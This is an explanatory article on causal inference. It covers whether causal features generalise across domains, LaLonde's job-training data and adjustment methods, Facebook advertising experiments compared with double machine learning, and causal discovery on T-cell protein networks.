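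Some figures for individual tasks come from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same benchmark data. The study gave all the features to an ordinary neural network and to one trained with IRM.

| Task | Ordinary: training domain | Ordinary: new domain | IRM: training domain | IRM: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.2% | 42.5% | 43.5% |
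| Income | 82.9% | 81.5% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

(IRM's diabetes scores varied enormously between runs, with a standard deviation above 30 points.)

How much the choice of features mattered depended on the task. For income, the new-domain accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot range from roughly 60% to 80%. For diabetes, they are all within about one percentage point of 83%, including the accuracy of a rule that predicts nobody has diabetes. This rule loses 4.7 points between the two domains because diagnoses are more common in the test groups. The ordinary network in the table loses 4.4, so its drop is hardly evidence that any relationship it learned stopped holding. Nastl and Hardt also repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the condition, and reached the same conclusions.

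The strict causal sets were also very weak. In seven of the 16 tasks, models that used them did little more than predict the commoner answer for everyone, which is unsurprising for diabetes when the model knows only a person's sex, education, marital status and smoking history. The larger causal set is a fairer competitor. Reddy and colleagues averaged new-domain accuracy over eight tasks, without tuning the methods:

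| Method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst domain) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx (evens out errors across domains) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did better with the larger set of features than with the strict set. Adding the remaining features helped two methods and slightly hurt three. The results are strong evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes. The evidence that clearly non-causal features add something is weaker and depends on using a good, well-tuned model.

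The results for anti-causal features, which are effects of the target, are the hardest to reconcile with the theory, which treats such features as a risk. In the five tasks that had them, models trained on anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

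Nastl and Hardt then checked whether the way they had sorted the features explained their results. They moved single features in and out of the causal sets, and in 14 of the tasks they tried 500 random subsets of the features. They also ran algorithms that try to learn the causes from data, but these seldom found any. Almost no selection of features beat using all of them. The exception was a task about whether a student answers a question correctly. Models did better in new schools without the feature recording which skill the question tests, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differed a lot between schools, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills to learn their effects, even if those effects are the same in every school.

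### The reply: labelled causes that shifted

The guarantee is a theorem, so if causal features did badly, one of its assumptions must have failed or the new domains must have been milder than the worst case. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings challenge whether the assumptions are realistic, not the theory.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, tried to explain the failure using Nastl and Hardt's appendix, which measures concept shift (a change between domains in how features relate to the target) for individual features. They examined three tasks where the causal features had done especially badly. Many of the features with the largest shifts were labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in the public health insurance task. Many non-causal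 features barely shifted. A model with all the features could therefore use stable relationships that the causal models lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured common causes affected the results. Another possibility is that the relationship between the target and a single cause changed because the other causes did. This can happen even if every label is right, since the theory predicts stability for the target given all its causes together.

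The diabetes task certainly has unmeasured causes, since its 25 features include neither age nor family history. Machlanski and colleagues also suggest that Nastl and Hardt should have checked each feature's stability before calling it causal. That criticism is less convincing, because a practitioner without data from the new domain could not run the check. Most people would have to sort features by expert knowledge instead, and Nastl and Hardt showed the results of doing so.

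### An example in which the result flips

Machlanski and colleagues also built a synthetic example where causal features do perform better. The target is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s sets the strength of the link between r and y. They set s to 1 in training and to either 1 or −1 at test time.

The simplest version has a single r, independent of x, with b = 1. Both r and the noise have variance 1. A regression on both features learns y ≈ ax + r, so its average squared error at test time is (s − 1)² + 1. A regression on x alone learns y ≈ ax, so its error is s² + 1.

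| s at test time | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Machlanski and colleagues also found that the better predictor changes between s = 1 and s = −1. The link does not have to reverse for this to happen. In this version of the arithmetic, the causal predictor does better as soon as the link falls below half its original strength.

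The example is slightly odd as a causal model. If the equation describes how y is produced, then r is a direct cause of y whose effect changes sign. To make r non-causal, we have to assume it stands in for some hidden variable. The arithmetic is the same either way, which shows that prediction depends on which relationships stay stable, and causal labels are only a guide to that.

### Whether the benchmarks can test the claim

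If causal features outperform other features only after a large enough shift, a benchmark without such a shift can't show their advantage. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) raised this problem in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They describe a condition called spurious correlation reversal, which the coloured digits have by design. Machlanski and colleagues cite it as an example of how strong a shift may have to be before a model that relies on the correlation loses its lead.

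Salaudeen and colleagues later proposed that a benchmark is a poor test of whether removing shortcuts helps when the models that score highest in the training domain also score highest in the new one. Many popular benchmarks show this pattern. If the shift made shortcuts harmful, the models that relied on them most would score higher in the training domain but lower in the new one.

By this standard, the 16 tasks probably do not test the theory's central case. Nastl and Hardt's simulations are consistent with this. They shifted the target, the features or the confounders by steadily larger amounts, and using all the features remained best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

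But this defence is circular if a benchmark counts as adequate only when causal features win on it, because then no result could count against them. Salaudeen and colleagues avoid this problem as long as someone checks for a reversal separately, before comparing the models. The defence also leaves open how often real domains differ so drastically. The 16 tasks cover changes that practitioners face, such as a new region, a new school or a different kind of insurance. Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods now have to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed, which seems fair.

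### Hidden causes and the features that stand in for them

In a 2026 paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, Reddy and colleagues propose that non-causal features help because of hidden confounding. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and food stamp use. These policies differ between states but are not in the data.

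One of their simulations has a hidden factor U, a feature X = 0.3U + noise, and an outcome Y = X − 2U + noise, so raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. The average of U is −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. If U and both noise terms have variance 1 within each domain, regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.45 in either domain but −1.07 when the two are pooled. The pooled model gets the direction of the effect wrong, even though X is a cause of Y.

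Fitting each domain separately gets the sign right. Adding features that U affects works even better, because they carry information about the missing cause. In the simulation, prediction error in new domains fell as Reddy and colleagues added up to 20 such features, none of which affected Y. This would explain why the survey year or a person's state can improve predictions without directly causing the outcome.

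The simulations are more convincing than the accompanying general theorem. The theorem implies that a feature that barely predicts the outcome within any one domain is almost useless overall. But if a hidden policy is the same for everyone in a state and raises both the feature and the outcome, the feature can predict the outcome well across states and hardly at all within them.

The evidence that hidden confounding explains the real tasks is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues show that the distributions of features and outcomes differ between domains in eight datasets, and they asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders. The same differences would appear if states had different eligibility rules, which would change the mechanism itself. In either case, a model restricted to the measured causes is no longer guaranteed to be reliable across domains.

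### When causal features should help

The case for causal features is strongest when the data include nearly all the direct causes, the mechanism stays the same, and the other features are expected to change a lot. A new way of recording data is a plausible example of such a change. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues of hospital models trained on records from 2001 and 2002. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw records became much less accurate, while models that used broader medical quantities, each combining several ways of recording the same thing, stayed accurate. This supports causal modelling only if those quantities reflect causes, but the choice of features does matter in this kind of shift.

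Causal features also make sense where a rare disaster would do more harm than slightly worse predictions every day. For ordinary shifts between similar domains, the results from the 16 tasks support using all available features.

These results don't apply to decisions about interventions, because every task scored predictions that nobody had acted on. High blood pressure can help a model find people in any state who have undiagnosed diabetes, but if it is only an effect of diabetes, lowering it will not prevent the disease. Nastl and Hardt point to the 1990s pneumonia score as a task that may need causal modelling.

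In the exposure and symptom example, the most accurate predictor of illness is the average of the two. Lowering either input alone by one point therefore lowers the predicted illness by half a point. In reality, suppressing the symptom would not change the illness, while lowering the exposure by one point would reduce it by a full point.

A model that uses exposure alone gets its effect right only because nothing else in the example affects both exposure and illness. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, a hidden factor affected both X and Y, and the pooled regression got the direction of X's effect wrong. An experiment that randomized X would have exposed the error.

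## Job training and online advertising: estimates checked against experiments

In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), the economist Robert LaLonde used a randomized experiment to check how well statistical adjustment estimates a programme's effect without one. The experiment tested a job-training programme that ran at ten American sites in the mid-1970s and gave people with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews with a counsellor. The participants were women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group that received no help.

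LaLonde's sample of men had 297 trainees and 425 controls. In 1975, before training, the two groups earned almost the same, $3,066 and $3,027 a year. In 1978, after training, the trainees earned $5,976 and the controls $5,090. The programme therefore raised the men's earnings by about $886 a year, with a standard error of $476. For women the figure was $851. (All these amounts are in 1982 dollars.)

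LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. The surveys were the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), the latter matched to Social Security records. Because the survey men were much better off than the trainees, LaLonde also made smaller groups of only the men who were out of work or poor.

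| Comparison group (men) | Raw difference in 1978 earnings | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | Adjusted for everything recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, not working in 1976 | −$4,020 | −$3,482 | $484 | −$792 |
| PSID, not working in 1975 or 1976 | $697 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
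| CPS, all | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, not working in 1976 | −$4,095 | −$1,675 | $226 | −$319 |
| CPS, not working in 1976 and poor in 1975 | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

Different methods gave similar estimates with the real control group, but with the survey men the estimates ranged from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. A more elaborate method, which tries to correct for hidden differences by modelling who joins the programme, gave estimates from a loss of $1,333 to a gain of $213.

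Some of the estimates are close to $886, but an economist without the experiment could not have known which. Most of the comparisons of earnings growth at least have the right sign, but LaLonde points out that a careful economist would probably have rejected them. The trainees were younger than the survey men, so their pay would have grown faster even without training. Their earnings had also dipped just before they joined, and would probably have recovered on their own.

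### What adjustment assumes

LaLonde wanted to estimate the programme's average effect on the people who took it, which is what they earned minus what they would have earned without training. The second amount is a counterfactual, so an analyst has to estimate it from other people who resemble the trainees. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) state exactly the two assumptions behind this step. The hospital predictions needed the same two assumptions.

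- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone trained carries no information about what they would have earned without training. In symbols, W ⊥ Y(0) | X, where W is training, Y(0) is earnings without it, and X is the list of recorded characteristics.
- **Overlap.** For every kind of trainee, the comparison group contains people of the same kind. In symbols, P(W = 1 | X) < 1.

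The probability P(W = 1 | X) is called the propensity score. In 1983, the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all the characteristics, it also holds given this one number. An analyst can then compare people with similar scores instead of matching them exactly on ten characteristics.

An invented example shows how adjustment works. Suppose there are 100 trainees, 80 of whom had no job the year before, and 1,000 men from a survey, 100 of whom had no job that year. Without training, men who had no job that year would earn $4,000 and the others would earn $14,000. Training raises everyone's earnings by $1,000.

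The trainees then average $7,000 and the survey men $13,000, so in the raw comparison training appears to lower earnings by $6,000. The propensity score is 80/180, or 0.44, for men who had no job and 20/920, or 0.02, for the rest. The analyst weights each survey man by e/(1 − e), where e is his propensity score. This weight is 0.8 for men who had no job and about 0.022 for the rest. The 100 jobless survey men now count as 80 people and the other 900 count as 20, the same mix as among the trainees. The survey men's weighted average is $6,000, so the estimated effect is $1,000, which is correct.

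Another way to estimate the effect of training is to fit a model that predicts earnings without training, then apply it to the trainees. Suppose the model wrongly predicts $5,000 instead of $4,000 for men who had no job. The trainees' predicted earnings without training are then $6,800, which makes the estimated effect only $200.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It subtracts the earnings model's average error on the survey men, weighted as before, from the model's prediction. The model is $1,000 too high for 80% of the weighted group, so its average error is $800, and subtracting that from $6,800 gives $6,000. If the earnings model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero among men of each kind, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct if either model is correct. It still requires unconfoundedness, because both models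 use only the recorded characteristics.

### Agreement between methods

In the 1990s, the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba recovered from old tapes LaLonde's data on the men. They kept the men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls. These men had been out of work for longer than those in LaLonde's full sample, and the experimental effect among them was $1,794, about twice the original $886. Dehejia and Wahba matched trainees to survey men by propensity score and came close to the experimental answer. Many later papers have used their subsample to benchmark new methods.

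Imbens and Xu reanalysed both samples with modern methods. The first obstacle was that many trainees had no close counterpart in the surveys, so any estimate for them depended on how a model extrapolated. In the Dehejia-Wahba subsample, 60% of trainees had been unemployed in 1975, compared with 11% of the CPS men, and 19% were married, compared with 71%. With the full PSID group, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to about $2,400.

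To improve overlap, Imbens and Xu dropped the trainees who least resembled anyone in the survey, then matched each remaining trainee to one survey man with a similar propensity score. They trimmed the experimental sample in the same way to give each set of trainees its own benchmark. With 185 trainees, cutting 16,000 comparison men to 185 raises the standard error by about 40% at most, because the number of trainees was already the main limit on precision. The table gives the range of nine adjusted estimates listed in their appendix, which use methods from ordinary regression to doubly robust methods based on machine learning.

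| Trainees | Survey | Experiment | Nine adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia-Wahba subsample | CPS | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 |
| Dehejia-Wahba subsample | PSID | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 |
| LaLonde's original men | CPS | $802 | −$604 to −$330 |
| LaLonde's original men | PSID | $569 | −$4,688 to −$3,153 |

After trimming, the choice of method affects the estimates much less than it did for LaLonde. But in three of the four rows, all nine methods give negative estimates of training's effect on earnings, while the experiment gives a positive one. Chance could explain some of these gaps, since standard errors of $500 or more are common here, but the gap in the last row is probably too large.

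The nine methods agree because they all estimate the difference in earnings between trainees and survey men with the same recorded characteristics. This difference equals the effect of training only if unconfoundedness holds. All nine methods assume that it does, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

The first row is the combination that most methodological papers have used. In slides for a talk, Imbens and Xu (2026) say of the resulting optimism, "Maybe we just got lucky." The extra year of earnings data explains only part of why the subsample works, and which men are in the sample seems to matter as well. When Imbens and Xu removed the 1974 information and repeated the trimming, the estimates with the CPS men fell to between $959 and $1,377. These were below the benchmark of $1,917 but still positive, unlike the estimates for LaLonde's full sample.

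Even in the favourable case, only the estimate of the average effect was accurate. Imbens and Xu also estimated the effect for men with each trainee's characteristics. With the experimental controls, these estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the untrimmed CPS group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 and were negative for more than a quarter of the trainees. An agency that used the untrimmed CPS estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many men for no good reason. Trimming made the two sets of estimates roughly agree, although the CPS estimates still varied more.

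### Testing for an effect that cannot exist

Most researchers have no experiment to check their estimates against, but they can still run a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome the treatment could not have affected. For example, training that began after 1975 cannot have changed earnings in 1975, so an estimated effect on 1975 earnings that is far from zero suggests that the adjustment missed a difference between the groups.

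Imbens and Xu ran this test on the Dehejia-Wahba subsample, using 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusting for the remaining characteristics, including 1974 earnings. With the experimental controls, the estimated "effect" was $265, with a standard error of $305, which is consistent with zero. With the CPS men, the nine adjusted estimates ran from −$1,587 to −$1,097, and with the PSID men, from −$4,347 to −$1,914. After trimming, all the CPS and PSID estimates were still statistically different from zero.

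The CPS comparison therefore fails the placebo test, although its estimate for 1978 was close to the right answer. The failure does not prove that the 1978 estimate is confounded, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test cannot do, and that adjustment may remove the bias. Alternatively, something unrecorded, such as perseverance, may affect both who joins a programme and what they earn. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a researcher without the experiment would have had no good grounds for trusting the estimate.

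Imbens and Xu contrast this with a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts, where winning depended in large part on chance. Winners and non-winners still differed, partly because some people buy more tickets and partly because not everyone answered the survey. The data included earnings for the six years before the win. The researchers adjusted for earnings in the first three years and used average earnings over the last three as the placebo outcome.

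In the raw comparison, the 194 winners of smaller prizes earned $5,410 a year less than non-winners after winning. Most of this gap already existed before they won, when they earned $4,580 a year less. The doubly robust estimate is that winning reduced earnings by $2,490 a year. The corresponding placebo estimate, for earnings before the win, is an increase of $180, with a standard error of $540. The method passes the placebo test convincingly, though the standard error leaves room for a bias of several hundred dollars.

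A comparison group can also look well matched and still give a badly wrong estimate. In LaLonde's study, one group from the PSID consisted of 118 women who had been on welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976. They resembled the experimental controls in age, schooling and race, and their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees'. Yet using them as the comparison group gave an estimated effect of roughly $2,900, more than three times the experimental figure. Similar earnings in 1975 did not guarantee that the two groups would have had similar earnings later without the training.

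### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. In the simplest version, the bias is the amount the hidden trait raises earnings, multiplied by how much more common the trait is among trainees than among similar men in the survey. Suppose an analyst estimates that training adds $1,000 a year to earnings. A trait that raises earnings by $4,000 a year would account for the whole effect if it were 25 percentage points more common among trainees, while one that raises them by $2,000 would have to be 50 points more common. The analyst then has to judge whether such a trait is plausible.

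That judgement is easier with a familiar benchmark, and Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings. Their version measures a confounder's strength by how much of the remaining variation in treatment and in outcome it explains. When the Dehejia-Wahba trainees were compared with the CPS men in a trimmed sample, the estimate was about $1,900. A hidden confounder as strong as 1975 earnings would reduce it only to $1,871, and one three times as strong to $1,800. With the PSID men, the estimate was higher, at about $2,500, but a confounder as strong as 1975 earnings would reduce it to −$271.

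The PSID result is clearly fragile. The CPS result looks robust, but the analysis compares hypothetical confounders with a recorded one and has no information about the actual unrecorded ones. After trimming on the propensity score, trainees and survey men may have similar 1975 earnings, which would make those earnings a weak benchmark for hidden confounders. Economists are still extending these methods. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) applies one to comparisons of earnings growth, again testing it on LaLonde's data.

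Software packages now run some checks of this kind automatically. DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, calls them refutation tests. The common ones are:

- **Placebo treatment.** The program shuffles who received the treatment and repeats the estimate, which should fall to about zero.
- **Random common cause.** It adds a column of random numbers to the characteristics, which should leave the estimate almost unchanged.
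- **Data subset.** It repeats the estimate on random parts of the data, which should give similar answers.
- **Simulated confounder.** It invents a hidden common cause of a chosen strength and reports how far the estimate moves. This is a form of sensitivity analysis.

The first three tests can catch programming mistakes and unstable estimates, but they cannot detect a missing confounder. If the survey in the invented training example had omitted last year's job, the analyst would estimate that training lowers men's earnings by $6,000. Shuffling who trained would bring the estimate to about zero, as it should. Adding a column of random numbers or dropping a random fifth of the men would leave it near −$6,000. The estimate would therefore pass all three tests despite having the wrong sign. The name "placebo" is confusing here because shuffling the treatment removes the confounding along with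 the effect, while the test on 1975 earnings leaves the confounding in place so that it can be detected.

### Facebook's experiments

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees and a handful of characteristics. Unconfoundedness might become believable with billions of records and thousands of variables. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this in *Close Enough?*, using 663 large advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States from late 2019 to early 2020. The data cover about 7.9 billion pairings of a user with an experiment.

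In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Users in the control group never saw the ad. When it won the auction for a space on their screen, Facebook showed them the runner-up instead. Users in the test group could see the ad, and in the median experiment 77% of them saw it at least once. To estimate the effect on those who saw the ad, the researchers in essence divided the difference in purchases between the two groups by the share of the test group that had seen it.

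They then discarded the control group and compared exposed with unexposed users inside the test group, which is all the data an advertiser has after an ordinary campaign. This comparison is heavily confounded. People who spend a lot of time online are more likely both to see an ad and to buy things online. Facebook also favours ads that it predicts a user will respond to, so intention to buy leads to exposure as well as to purchase:

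- intention to buy → Facebook's prediction → sees the ad
- intention to buy → purchase

To adjust for these differences, Gordon and colleagues had more than 5,000 features per user, including age, number of friends, interests, recent clicks, and purchases from the same advertiser in the previous month. The features also included Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond, which helps decide who wins the auction.

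### Double machine learning, step by step

The main method, double machine learning, is doubly robust estimation with two precautions that make it safe to use flexible models such as neural networks. Gordon and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. **Split the users into three random parts.**
2. **Train two networks on two of the parts.** One predicts whether a user sees the ad, which gives the propensity score. The other predicts whether the user buys, given the features and whether they saw the ad.
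3. **Estimate the effect on the third part.** The second network predicts how many exposed users would have bought without the ad. The program corrects this prediction using the network's errors on unexposed users, weighted by e/(1 − e) as in the training example.
4. **Rotate and average.** Each part takes a turn as the one held out, and the final estimate is the average of the three.

The split guards against overfitting. A network that has memorised some users' purchases makes very small errors for those users, which would distort the correction in step 3. The program therefore computes the correction using only users the networks were not trained on.

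Flexible models are constrained during training so that they don't fit noise, but this makes them slightly and systematically wrong. The correction reduces the effect of these errors on the final estimate. In the doubly robust formula, the remaining bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so if each is off by about a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

Gordon and colleagues measured several outcomes in many of the experiments, which gave 1,673 comparisons and required training more than 10,000 networks. They also tried an older method that groups users into 100 bands by propensity score and compares exposed and unexposed users within each band.

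### How far off the estimates were

The results are in terms of lift, the percentage by which the ad increased purchases (or another action) among people who saw it. If 1.2% of them buy and 1.0% would have bought anyway, the lift is 20%.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity-score bands | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
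| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

(The last column is the median gap between the two lifts for the same campaign, in percentage points. It can exceed the gap between the medians because some estimates were far too low.)

An advertiser using double machine learning would typically have estimated that an ad raised purchases by about 25%, when it actually raised them by about 5%. In 75% of the campaigns with a clear experimental effect, the estimate differed significantly from the experimental result.

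Double machine learning came closer to the truth than the raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in about four-fifths of cases. It removed at least 80% of the error in a fifth to two-fifths of them, depending on the outcome, but an advertiser without an experiment cannot tell which campaigns those are. Errors were large even for ads aimed at new customers, though smaller than for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the company, probably because the second group contains more people who were going to buy anyway.

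### Why 5,000 features were not enough

Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook runs a separate auction each time an ad space comes up. Whether a user sees an ad depends on whether it enters that auction, whether it wins, and whether the user scrolls far enough. The features, though numerous, mostly describe the user on the Sunday before the campaign began. If someone starts looking for running shoes on the following Wednesday, they are more likely to buy shoes, and the platform can update its predictions during the campaign, but their Sunday data would be the same as for someone with no interest in running.

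A more flexible model cannot recover information missing from its inputs. Predicting exposure better would not necessarily help either. If a network could predict perfectly who sees an ad, overlap would fail, because no exposed user would have an unexposed counterpart. The method relies on chance to determine some of the exposure, as when a user misses an ad while away hiking for a week, and on recorded features to explain the rest.

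The diagnosis is plausible, but Gordon and colleagues could not test it directly because Facebook did not keep the auction-level data. They cite one supporting study, by Tunuguntla (2021), who bought ads through a purpose-built bidding system that recorded every bid request. Using this data, Tunuguntla recovered the effect that an experiment had found. Large platforms run billions of auctions a day and would need a strong reason to store all that data. Of the three researchers on Gordon's team, Moakler worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the other two were part-time employees there so that they could access the data. Their finding that common methods exaggerate the effects of ads is not obviously convenient for a company that sells them.

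### Predicting effects from past experiments

If adjustment fails and experiments are too expensive to run for every campaign, a platform can try to learn from the experiments it already has. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023; revised 2026) treats each past experiment as one training example. The inputs are facts about the campaign, and the target is the effect the experiment measured. The trained model predicts the effect of campaigns that had no control group.

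Some of the model's inputs would be serious mistakes in an ordinary causal analysis. One is the number of last-click conversions, which are purchases by people who had recently clicked on the ad. Many of these people would have bought anyway, so the count is a poor measure of what the ad caused, but it can still help predict it. Suppose that in past experiments, the ad caused 20 of every 100 last-click purchases for well-known shops and 60 of every 100 for new ones. If a well-known shop has 200 last-click purchases, the ad probably caused about 40 of them. Because the experiments have already dealt with the confounding, the model only has to learn what share of last-click purchases the ad causes for each kind of campaign.

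Gordon and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,226 experiments from Meta. It predicted how many purchases and other actions a campaign caused per dollar spent, with an R² of 0.88 on campaigns it had not seen. (R² is the share of the variation between campaigns that the predictions account for.) The standard industry measure, last-click conversions within seven days, had an R² of 0.19. An advertiser using the predictions to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost would reach a different decision from one based on an experiment in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last-click.

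Decisions improve less than the gain in R² suggests, because many campaigns are so good or so bad that any measure leads to the right decision. The 0.88 also calls for some caution, because the researchers computed some inputs and the target from the same users, so a lucky week of sales in the test group raises both. They argue that this is unlikely to matter much.

The method needs two assumptions in place of unconfoundedness. The past experiments must be representative of the campaigns it is applied to, and the relationship between a campaign's features and its effect must stay the same. Gordon and colleagues tested both by leaving out whole groups of campaigns from training:

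- For new campaigns by advertisers already in the data, R² was 0.87. For advertisers the model had never seen, it was 0.72.
- Predicting ads aimed at new customers from ads aimed at previous visitors cost less than one percentage point of R².
- Predicting travel companies from all other companies cost 25 points.
- Predicting one year's campaigns from other years cost about 21 points.

The method's accuracy also depends on the number of experiments used for training. R² was 0.37 with 50 experiments and reached 0.72 only with 400. A single advertiser could rarely run that many, so the method suits platforms, and Amazon's advertising business already uses a version of it. The researchers warn that each platform would have to check the method's accuracy for itself.

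The tests cannot fully settle whether the experiments are representative, because they cover only campaigns from advertisers who chose to run an experiment. Advertisers who never run experiments may differ in ways that the features don't capture. A platform could remove this doubt by choosing at random which campaigns to test.

The second assumption may also weaken once people act on the predictions. If advertisers learn that clicks raise their ads' predicted effect, they have a reason to design ads that attract clicks without selling anything, which would break the old relationship between clicks and sales. The platform would find out only by continuing to run experiments and comparing the results with the predictions.

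## Protein and gene networks: testing a learned causal graph

The job-training and advertising studies each measured the effect of one treatment. Biologists often want a whole causal graph, showing which of a cell's many molecules affect which others. Testing every pair of molecules in a separate experiment would take years, so causal discovery algorithms try to learn the graph from data.

The usual real-world test case comes from human T cells, a type of immune cell whose proteins pass on signals by chemically switching each other on. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) measured 11 proteins and fatty molecules in thousands of single T cells under nine conditions. In seven of these, they added a chemical that activates or blocks a particular molecule.

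Their algorithm produced a graph with 17 arrows. Fifteen matched well-established connections, though one of those pointed the wrong way. Earlier papers had reported the other two. The graph missed only three well-known connections. Biologists had needed about two decades of experiments to assemble the same network.

### How an algorithm learns a graph

The PC algorithm, a classic method from 1991, shows the basic idea most clearly. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) build on it in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*. It works in three steps:

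1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, or if they become independent once some set of other variables is held fixed.
3. Turn the remaining lines into arrows wherever the pattern of independences allows only one direction.

Three of the proteins in the T-cell data form a chain, Raf → Mek → Erk. Suppose the relationships are linear with normally distributed noise, and the correlations are 0.8 between Raf and Mek, 0.5 between Mek and Erk, and 0.4 between Raf and Erk. Because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the path through Mek accounts for the correlation between Raf and Erk. Among cells with the same level of Mek, knowing Raf's level doesn't help predict Erk's, so the algorithm removes the direct link between Raf and Erk.

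That leaves Raf – Mek – Erk without arrowheads. The reversed chain and a graph in which Mek causes both Raf and Erk would produce the same independences, so the three graphs are observationally equivalent. The algorithm can find directions only in a different pattern, where two unrelated proteins both activate a third. The two are independent overall but become correlated among cells with the same level of the third, so both arrows must point into the third protein.

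Sachs and colleagues used another kind of algorithm, which scores each candidate graph on how well it fits the data and how simple it is, then changes one arrow at a time to improve the score. This method uses the same independences, because an arrow between two proteins adds complexity without improving the fit if other arrows already explain their dependence. They kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 high-scoring graphs, and the resulting graph had no arrow from Raf to Erk.

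The algorithm inferred the directions of the connections largely from the chemical interventions. When Sachs and colleagues gave it data from 1,200 cells without any interventions, it found ten connections but could not determine the direction of any of them, and it missed ten others.

### What the algorithm has to assume

Learning a graph from independences usually takes three assumptions, and the T-cell data put pressure on all of them.

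The algorithm assumes that the measured proteins have no hidden common causes. Two of the proteins, p38 and Jnk, are correlated because PKC and PKA affect both. The algorithm correctly left out an arrow between them, but only because the researchers had measured PKC and PKA. Without those measurements, it could have explained the correlation only by connecting p38 and Jnk.

**Faithfulness** means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose one protein raises another by one unit directly but also activates an inhibitor that lowers it by one unit. The two proteins would look independent, and the PC algorithm would remove the line between them. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, found an apparent violation in the T-cell data, where Mek and Erk show no dependence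 even though the accepted network has an arrow from Mek to Erk.

The learned graph cannot contain loops, but feedback loops are common in cells. Blocking Mek with a chemical changes the level of Raf, although Raf is supposed to be the cause and Mek the effect. Either Mek also affects Raf, or the chemical acts on more than Mek. Sachs and colleagues thought loops were the most likely reason their algorithm missed three known connections.

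### Why the accepted graph is uncertain

Researchers usually score an algorithm on the T-cell data by counting the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn its graph into the accepted network. But they don't all use the same network. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one with 17 arrows, Eulig and colleagues use one with 19, and *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) uses one with 20.

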